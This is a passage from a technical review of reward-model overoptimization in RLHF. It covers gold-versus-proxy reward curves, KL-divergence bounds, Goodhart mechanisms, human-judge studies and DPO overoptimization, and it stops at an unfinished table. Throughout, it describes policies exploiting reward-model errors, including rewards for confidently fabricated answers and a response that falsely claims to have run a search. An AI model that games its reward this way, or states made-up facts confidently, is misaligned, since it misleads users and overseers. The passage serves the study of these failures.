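The bound is little use for forecasting once a policy has moved far from the data-generating policy. C_policy is at least exp(KL/2), so it is at least 148 when the KL divergence is 10 nats. At that distance, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless √M is below 0.007. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers usually can't observe M, because pairwise labels don't reveal the true reward of either response.

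In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how each shift affects ranking. They took a public reward model from OpenAssistant and the summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
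|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words, and the reward model was again more sensitive to changes in the responses. Even completely random prompts reduced its accuracy less than the researchers had expected. This makes sense for summaries, since a reader can often tell which of two is better written without seeing the original post, but the prompt may matter more for a question with one right answer. Moderate damage to the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident on mildly unfamiliar text. Its confidence fell far enough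 to match its accuracy only when the text was close to nonsense.

This design keeps the underlying comparisons the same, so the drop in accuracy doesn't come from a policy that produces more similar responses. However, the labels came from people who read the English versions, and translation can turn the better summary into the worse one. LeVine and colleagues also say that random word changes don't represent any real shift. More importantly, neither experiment selects responses that the reward model overrates, so a loss of seven points may greatly understate the effect of optimization.

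*Generalization Analogies* (2023) gives another reason to distinguish the size of a shift from its direction. It tests reward models built on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, under 69 distribution shifts. The reward models performed very well under the most extreme shifts, partly because they tend to favor text to which a language model assigns high probability, which is often the better answer. They often failed on carefully designed shifts, such as prompts that offered $100 for answering incorrectly.

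### Accuracy and the quality of the final policy

The mismatch between fixed pairs and the policy's own pairs may explain a result from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, either by naming the better story immediately or by reasoning first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often than the immediate judges did at every size tested. But when the judges supplied preferences for training a policy, the immediate judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy's peak rating from the gold judge was 961 Elo points with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501 by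 step 460.

Raychev and colleagues measured agreement on human stories but not on the policy's own stories, and they stress that these are different measurements. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so their accuracy on the policy's stories is only one possible explanation.

High on-policy accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes a reward model that ranks every pair as the gold model does but gives nearly equal scores to all of the policy's likely responses. This weakens the training signal, and the gold reward rose much more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models that separated the responses better. Across the reward models in that experiment, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's pairs, 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores,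 and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the model deliberately built to give nearly equal scores, and accuracy should matter more in longer runs, where reward hacking has time to develop. At the same gold reward, policies trained with more accurate reward models were typically closer to the initial policy in KL divergence.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Misranking two poor answers that the policy rarely gives does little harm, but preferring D to B can ruin the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors help policy-gradient training and proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these weighted versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes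 still weak.

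## How do proxy and gold reward separate as divergence grows?

The harm from a reward model's mistakes depends on how far gold reward falls short of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment to measure that shortfall over a wide range of divergences.

### The experiment

Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned for two epochs on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons for all the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller proxies ranked responses barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so Gao and colleagues dropped them. The PPO runs had no KL penalty and used mostly default settings, and the researchers warn that other settings might produce other trends.

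The gold model's labels recorded only which response scored higher, so a proxy trained on them can't learn by how much, and the size of its score differences means little. The researchers corrected this after the runs by rescaling each proxy's scores. Rescaling leaves every ranking unchanged, so it has no effect on best-of-n. They thought it unlikely to matter for PPO either, because their optimizer, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

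Measuring best-of-n separately for every n would waste most of the samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics behind these experiments, describes a more efficient method. Draw N responses to a prompt, score them all with both reward models, and sort them by proxy reward from worst (rank 1) to best (rank N). If you then chose n of them at random, the response with rank i would be the best of your choice with probability

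C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each gold reward by this probability and adding up gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-n. With N = 4 and n = 2, for example, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. One set of samples therefore gives the curve for every n up to N. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so the curve will look smoother than separate measurements would.

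Clean trends appear only after averaging over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with responses ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model's ranking was also wrong.

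### Two fitted curves

On average, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the gold reward of the reference policy to 0 and fitted one formula for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. The researchers found these forms by trying various formulas on their data, without a theory that predicted them.

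Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Gold reward returns to the reference policy's level when the bracketed factor in each formula is zero. Squaring d gives the divergence in nats.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
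| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at the return to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL at the return to zero | α²/β² | exp(2α/β) |

The return to zero always comes at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and at e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning. (The caption to a plot of peak gold rewards in the 2022 paper gives the formula α/(2β), but that is the peak's location, not its height.)

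Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. Gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 2 × 10¹¹ samples. Drawing that many is impractical, so a developer using this reward model could lose some of the gains from best-of-n, but gold reward would not fall below the reference policy's.

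For reinforcement learning, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values. Gold reward then peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats. If d kept growing linearly, a run that was 1 nat from the reference policy after 100 steps would reach 55 nats after about 740 steps, so the return to zero is a practical concern in this case. For comparison, OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

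The reinforcement learning peak is also more sensitive to β, because the formula for its location has β inside an exponential. Reducing β by a fifth in each example moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 9.8 nats and the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

The logarithmic form can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and tried two alternatives. The first replaces log d with log(1 + d), which gives a slope of α at the origin, but it extrapolated substantially worse. The second, d(α − βd^γ), adds a third coefficient, γ, which was small in the best fits. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

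### How well the curves predict gold reward

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data accurately predicted the new gold rewards. The extension used sixty times as many samples but increased d by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2.

For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted to the low-divergence part of each run matched the rest well. This is weaker evidence, though, because the researchers had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

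A developer can fit the best-of-n curve by dividing each gold reward by d and fitting a straight line, since R/d = α − βd. (For reinforcement learning, R/d is linear in log d.) The peak's location depends on the slope of that line, which is hard to determine from early data. In the invented best-of-n example, exact gold rewards at n = 4 and n = 16 would put the peak at the correct 6.25 nats. If the measurement at n = 16 were 5 per cent too high, the same calculation would put it at 12.4 nats. So even a formula of the right shape can forecast the stopping point poorly, unless the gold rewards are very precise or extend close to the peak.

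### Reward model size, data and policy size

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxies grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β changed. These trends let the researchers predict the peak gold reward for different reward model sizes.

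Because α is constant in the reinforcement learning fit and log 1 = 0, the fitted gold reward at 1 nat is α whatever the value of β. Policies trained with the 3-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter proxies therefore have the same fitted gold reward at 1 nat, and the larger proxy has an advantage only above that point. Below 1 nat, the formula predicts higher gold reward for proxies with higher β, which is another sign that it fails near the origin.

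The trend in β may also make large proxies look better than they are. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say their set-up probably underestimates overoptimization increasingly as the proxy approaches the gold model's size, and their largest proxy was half that size. Part of the fall in β could therefore come from larger proxies imitating the gold model more closely, a benefit that a reward model trained on human judgements wouldn't get.

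The effect of data was less regular. For a 12-million-parameter proxy, more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β didn't follow a clean trend. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law relating gold reward to the number of comparisons.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that treats both responses in every pair as equally likely to be preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the validation loss only to 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times reduced it to 0.684 and didn't improve the optimized policy's gold reward. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps but reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially higher gold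 reward, so the improvement came from the additional comparisons. Larger proxies didn't seem to need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold of about 2,000, although the researchers mention that some of OpenAI's other internal findings contradicted this.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. The validation pairs came from the policy's own responses, so the result may not hold when validation loss is measured on other data.

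To test the effect of policy size, they optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although they had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

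"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may work like Bayesian updating. The reference policy acts as the prior, the reward reweights it, and a larger policy simply starts from a better model of the human demonstrations. If so, a proxy tested with a small policy could be used with a larger one at about the same divergence. The experiments compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to rely on this prediction, especially for policies far larger than 6 billion parameters.

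### Why proxy reward rises with the square root of KL

Proxy reward kept rising throughout these runs, eventually roughly in proportion to d. A short argument explains why it can't rise much faster. It uses the penalized objective, with τ for the penalty strength, as in the blue-sky example, to avoid confusion with the fitted β. The maximum of that objective is τ log Z, so for any policy π and any positive τ,

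average of r under π − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses. Shift the rewards so that they average zero under the reference policy, which makes the first term the gain in reward. If the reference policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Z is exp(σ²/(2τ²)), and rearranging gives

gain ≤ τ KL + σ²/(2τ)

This is true for every τ, not only for a penalty that somebody used in training, so we can choose the τ that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is σ/√(2KL). Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and together they give

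gain ≤ σ√(2KL) = √2 σd

Aouad and colleagues use essentially this derivation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the inequality for any sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy π was found, so, as Mroueh points out, a better optimization algorithm can't exceed the limit.

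The penalized optimum reaches the limit exactly when the rewards are normally distributed, and best-of-n comes close. The table gives the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (σ = 1).

| n | d | Average gain | Limit, √2 d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

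Reward grows faster with KL divergence when its distribution has a heavier tail. Suppose rewards have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that each extra point makes a score e times rarer. The best of n draws then exceeds the mean by about log n − 0.42, which is the KL divergence plus 0.58. The gain therefore grows linearly with KL rather than with its square root, and at n = 60,000 it is 10.6, compared with 4.27 for a standard normal distribution. For tails between these two cases, Mroueh's bound adds a term proportional to KL to the square-root term.

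The inequality also limits how far a reward can fall, since the same argument applies to −r. If the gold rewards have light tails and a standard deviation of 1, gold reward can't drop more than √2 d below the reference policy's. The invented best-of-n parabola would break this limit at about 146 nats, far beyond what any best-of-n experiment could reach, so a curve of this kind can't hold at every divergence.

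*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact result, showing that the gain in mean proxy reward at the penalized optimum depends on the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. The formula for the optimum makes the gain equal to τ times that sum. In the blue-sky example at τ = 0.5, the two divergences are 2.31 and 1.63 nats, and half their sum is 1.97, which matches the rise in mean proxy reward from 0.14 to 2.11. Reverse KL alone therefore isn't enough to predict proxy reward unless the shape of the reward distribution is known.

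### Forecasting the gap

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward. For best-of-n, the curve looked linear in d but was slightly concave, and a linear fit didn't work well. Normally distributed rewards would have made the curve very slightly convex, as the average gains in the table show. The concavity therefore suggests that very high proxy scores were rarer than a normal distribution would imply. Repeated responses could also have made the curve concave, because they make the true divergence smaller than the best-of-n formula gives.

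The researchers also fitted the gold reward formulas to the proxy rewards. The values of β were much smaller, as expected, because the proxy curves never turned down. But when extrapolated to higher divergences, these fits systematically underestimated the proxy reward for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The proxy curves also bent at low divergence, and some of the smallest proxies and datasets gave unusual results.

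This makes the proxy–gold gap harder to forecast than gold reward alone. If proxy reward were exactly γd for some constant γ, the gap for best-of-n would be

γd − d(α − βd) = (γ − α)d + βd²

With γ = 1.2 and the invented α and β from before, the gap would be 0.4 at 1 nat, 1.75 at 6.25 nats and 2.6 at 10 nats. At 10 nats the proxy reward would be 3.8, so forecasting it 10 per cent too low would understate the gap by nearly 0.4, even if the gold forecast were perfect. This problem affects only forecasts made before a run. During the run, the developer can read the proxy reward from the training log, so only the gold reward is uncertain.

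### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and the two coefficients

Gold reward doesn't have to peak and then fall when the reward model is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the gold reward. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The existence of proxy errors therefore isn't enough to explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

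They looked for one in a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Goodhart's law is the observation, originally from economics, that a measure becomes less useful once people try to maximize it. The simplest mechanism in the taxonomy is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average gold reward of responses with a proxy reward of c is

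c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a gain of 3 in proxy reward comes with a gain of 2 in gold reward. The rest of the proxy gain comes from selecting outputs that the proxy happens to overrate. Gold reward still rises whenever proxy reward does, so this mechanism alone can't make gold reward peak and then fall.

Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is greater than α, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as the part of the gain that came from selecting this noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs outside the reward model's training data, where the relation between proxy and gold reward is weaker.

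The fall in gold reward supports this interpretation, since bell-curve noise can't cause it. So does the decrease in β with proxy size, if larger reward models extrapolate better. Both pieces of evidence are indirect, because the experiment didn't test whether the responses that lowered gold reward were unlike the training data, for example by giving them an out-of-distribution score.

Mroueh derives a bound on gold reward that has a square-root term and a negative term proportional to a KL divergence, much like the best-of-n formula. The decline in the bound comes from Mroueh's assumption that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to that divergence, so the result doesn't settle how proxy and gold reward separate. The negative term also uses the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward, rather than that of the policy trained on the proxy.

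The reinforcement learning results fit the interpretation of α less well. A larger reward model should make less noisy judgements, which would give gold reward a steeper initial slope and a higher α. Yet a single α worked for all proxy sizes. The split between α and β in the logarithmic formula also depends on the unit of divergence. If we measured KL in bits, the invented values of 1 and 0.5 would become 0.91 and 0.42 for the same curve, and their ratio would rise from 2 to 2.18. It is hard to see how α could measure noise if its size relative to β depends on the unit. The interpretation makes more sense for best-of-n, where α is the slope at the origin.

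Noise could also explain some of what Gao and colleagues attribute to β. Their argument that noise can't produce a peak assumes that the noise follows a bell curve or is tightly bounded. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the reference policy. Gold reward could then rise under light optimization and fall back towards zero as outputs were increasingly selected for extreme errors, even if the reward model worked no worse on unfamiliar text.

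A gold reward below zero would be harder to attribute to independent noise. Under best-of-n or at the penalized optimum, a response with a higher proxy reward always has a higher density ratio. If the noise is independent of gold reward, better responses are at least as likely as worse ones to get a high proxy reward, so selection can't lower the average gold reward below its starting value. The return to zero is therefore more informative than the peak about which kind of error a reward model has.

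A reader of Gao and colleagues' forum post about the paper doubted that different Goodhart effects would separate neatly into two coefficients. The researchers replied that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly but that the rest is "a bit blurry". The main text of the conference version keeps the interpretation of α but omits the passage on β. Gao and colleagues also warned in the original paper that the fitted curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

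The formula for reinforcement learning does lead to a prediction that someone could test. Suppose a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times, and that the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining would therefore add βd log k to gold reward without changing the loss from noise, as measured by α. In the invented example, four rounds covering the distance to the original peak would raise gold reward there from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. Otherwise, the formula would predict unlimited gold reward from enough short rounds, even though each round would stay near the origin, where the formula is known to be wrong.

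## Do the same curves appear with human judges, other optimizers and more preference data?

Gao and colleagues used one gold model both to label the training pairs and to judge the optimized policies. Other experiments have replaced that judge with people, a second reward model or GPT-4. Some have also changed the optimizer or the number of comparisons.

### People as judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already run a version of the experiment with human judges in 2020. They trained policies with PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and one policy ended up about 250 nats from the reference policy. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries the posts' authors had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and the reward model's predictions eventually became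 anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

The rise and fall also appears with human judges, so it isn't an artefact of using a reward model as the judge. However, Stiennon and colleagues didn't fit a formula to the human results, and they plotted a win rate, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A win-rate curve flattens near the top even if the underlying score keeps rising steadily.

Three of the policies, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the reference policy. Halving the coefficient therefore increased the divergence fivefold, compared with the fourfold increase predicted by the bell-curve formula σ²/(2β²).

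The final policies, trained against newer reward models, ended 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion) from their starting points. Both distances exceed the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI later gave as the typical peak, but labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the reward model's training data now included about 8,300 pairs in which both summaries came from the earlier policies at 9.4 or 19.0 nats, so a policy at 18 nats wasn't necessarily far from that data.

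Stiennon and colleagues also measured on-policy ranking accuracy with human labels. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised policy, the reward model of the same size agreed with labellers 69.7 per cent of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other. On pairs from the optimized policy, reward model agreement fell to 62 per cent. Agreement between labellers and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell from about 57 to about 50 per cent. Nobody had optimized these policies for ROUGE, so this drop suggests that the pairs had become harder to rank, which could also explain part of the drop for the reward models.

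Some of the reward models' exploitable errors were simple. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about a quarter of the time. But the larger model did worse on another test, scoring a post's title repeated twice higher than the title alone in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for the smaller model.

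Labellers also judged best-of-n summaries with n up to 2,048, a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. Selecting by ROUGE reached its peak quality at a smaller n than selecting by any of three reward models, and the peak was much lower. So the location of the peak also depends on the proxy when humans judge quality.

### A second model trained on the other half

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cheaper check than repeated human evaluation. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. To make the two models' scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of held-out samples from its scores.

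The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the higher average score. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter one, so the researchers concluded that larger reward models are more robust. They capped responses at 32 tokens in these runs, which left the policies little room to exploit a preference for length.

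A simple decomposition shows what this check can miss. Write g for the gold reward, s for the error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ for the errors that each makes alone:

r₁ = g + s + e₁

r₂ = g + s + e₂

The split-data gap is the average of e₁ − e₂ over the optimized policy's outputs, while the proxy–gold gap is the average of s + e₁. The split-data gap leaves out the shared error s because it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. In the blue-sky example, the reward model overrates D by 5 points. If a second model shared 4 of those points and had no error of its own, the split-data gap on D would be 1.

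Bai and colleagues warn that correlated failures make the experiment inconclusive, and there are good reasons to expect such failures with their data. The same pool of crowdworkers labelled both halves. These workers often preferred responses with broken web links, and the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, so a model trained on either half would learn to tolerate fabricated claims that are stated confidently.

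One test case has two answers to a question about US elections. In the first, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the second, it claims to have run the search and gives wrong figures for the Electoral College. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. The researchers point out that people wrote both answers, whereas models generated all the training pairs, so the bad answer may have been out of distribution.

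They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a later training run. The policy improved significantly according to the crowdworkers, but by less than the reward model predicted. Both measures rose, so this is a proxy–gold gap without overoptimization.

Part of that gap came from the earlier turns of the conversations rather than the latest response. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation other models had written, but in the crowdworker tests, the models being compared had written all the earlier replies as well. When the researchers used the reward model to score the conversations from those tests, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. Replacing its scores with simple choices between responses made little further difference, so exaggerated score differences weren't the main problem. In a long conversation, optimization shifts the prompts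 as well as the responses, because each of the policy's replies becomes part of the next prompt.

### Optimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO and similar direct alignment methods also make policies worse when optimization goes too far. They compared three methods, which differ in how they penalize the quantity

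z = β log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)]

where a is the preferred response and b the rejected one. The losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(z)
- IPO: (z − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)

DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows, so every increase in the preferred response's relative probability reduces it further. IPO's loss is lowest at z = 1 and rises beyond it.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained each size with three methods and seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with the human-written ones, and the researchers used the policy's win rate in place of gold reward.

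Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew under all three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. The runs with the weakest constraints did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO reached lower divergences than the other two methods at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. Further runs with Gemma 2 2B, on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

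The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The comparison supports using d as the horizontal axis but doesn't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas is right. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so similar curves are hard to tell apart.

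GPT-4 differs from Gao and colleagues' gold model as a stand-in for human judges because people, rather than GPT-4, labelled the training pairs. A fall in win rate can therefore reflect either an error in learning the human preferences or a disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

There is no separate proxy curve to compare with the win rates. DPO's implicit reward for a response is β log (π/π_ref), apart from a constant for each prompt. The average of this term over the policy's own outputs is β times the KL divergence, so it rises with divergence by definition. How accurately the implicit reward ranked the comparisons had little or no correlation with win rates for the DPO and SLiC policies. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

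Larger policies overoptimized less. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and declined almost immediately. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so making it larger changes both at once. This could explain the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found almost the same peak for two policy sizes but also found that larger reward models withstood more optimization.

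Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the comparisons only loosely constrain the policy. Suppose a dataset covers two responses to a prompt, with one label favouring each, and a third response never appears. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy can meet this condition whether it never produces the third response or produces it 99 per cent of the time.

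They also trained small recurrent networks on an artificial task with three choices at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. The networks first imitated three sequences and then learned from a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that appeared in neither stage. DPO's results varied noticeably between runs, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well. A policy can therefore shift towards outputs absent from its training data even when no reward model has scored them too highly.

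Length explains some of the overoptimization in the summarization runs. The researchers regressed the log-ratio of each sampled response on its length and recorded R², the share of the variation that length explains. R² was highest for the smallest model, and higher at small divergences than at large ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to diverge, learns the simplest feature first. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse, so the models were evidently exploiting other errors too.

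There is little evidence outside text. Rafailov and colleagues say overoptimization has persisted where others applied direct alignment to image generation and control, and Stiennon and colleagues cite similar behaviour with learned rewards in robotics. Neither paper plots those results against divergence, so it is unclear whether d would be a useful axis in those domains.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

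More preference data makes a reward model more accurate, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, added about 1.1 percentage points to accuracy on held-out comparisons. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data in which accuracy rises as 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data also adds about one percentage point.

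For gold reward, where Gao and colleagues found no clean trend with data, Aouad and colleagues propose a law. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More precisely, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are candidate answers to any given prompt. The limit from K is the √2 σd inequality for normally distributed rewards.

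The limit from M arises for a different reason. In their model, each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a bell curve, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average are candidates for a new prompt. The best any policy can do is pick the best of those candidates, or an unknown response when all of them look bad.

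Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice, counted as zero when the policy picks an unknown response. For any positive t,

t × average of Z ≤ log(average of exp(tZ)) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With full overlap between prompts (p = 1), the limit is:

| Comparisons, M | log(1 + 2M), nats | Largest possible gain |
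|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.77σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.69σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16σ |
| 600,000 | 14.0 | 5.29σ |

Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons adds 0.69 nats, just as doubling n does in best-of-n, and raises the limit on the gain by less than 3 per cent. Less overlap lowers the limit. At p = 0.001, 300,000 comparisons give 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.58σ.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, one can compare every pair among 774 responses and find the best. The logarithm of 774 is 6.65, half of 13.3, so for large datasets the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2. A knockout tournament could find the best of 300,001 responses with the same number of comparisons, but each round's pairs would depend on earlier results, and the theory requires the pairs to be chosen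 in advance. Noisy labels leave the upper limit unchanged and reduce the guaranteed gain.

They conclude that developers should let the divergence budget grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Overoptimization does not occur in the theorem's own setting, because the proxy reward for each response is its average gold reward given the labels. Mean proxy reward and mean gold reward are therefore equal under any policy that learns only from those labels. Past the limit, the best achievable gain levels off, and any decline has to come from a reward model that uses its data less well than this proxy does.

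### How well the data law fits

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron series as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test the proxies, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

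They then fitted a straight line to these peaks, plotted against various functions of M. In some settings they drew the labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. They also replaced best-of-n with the exponential weighting that is optimal under a KL penalty. The table shows R² for some of the settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
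|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
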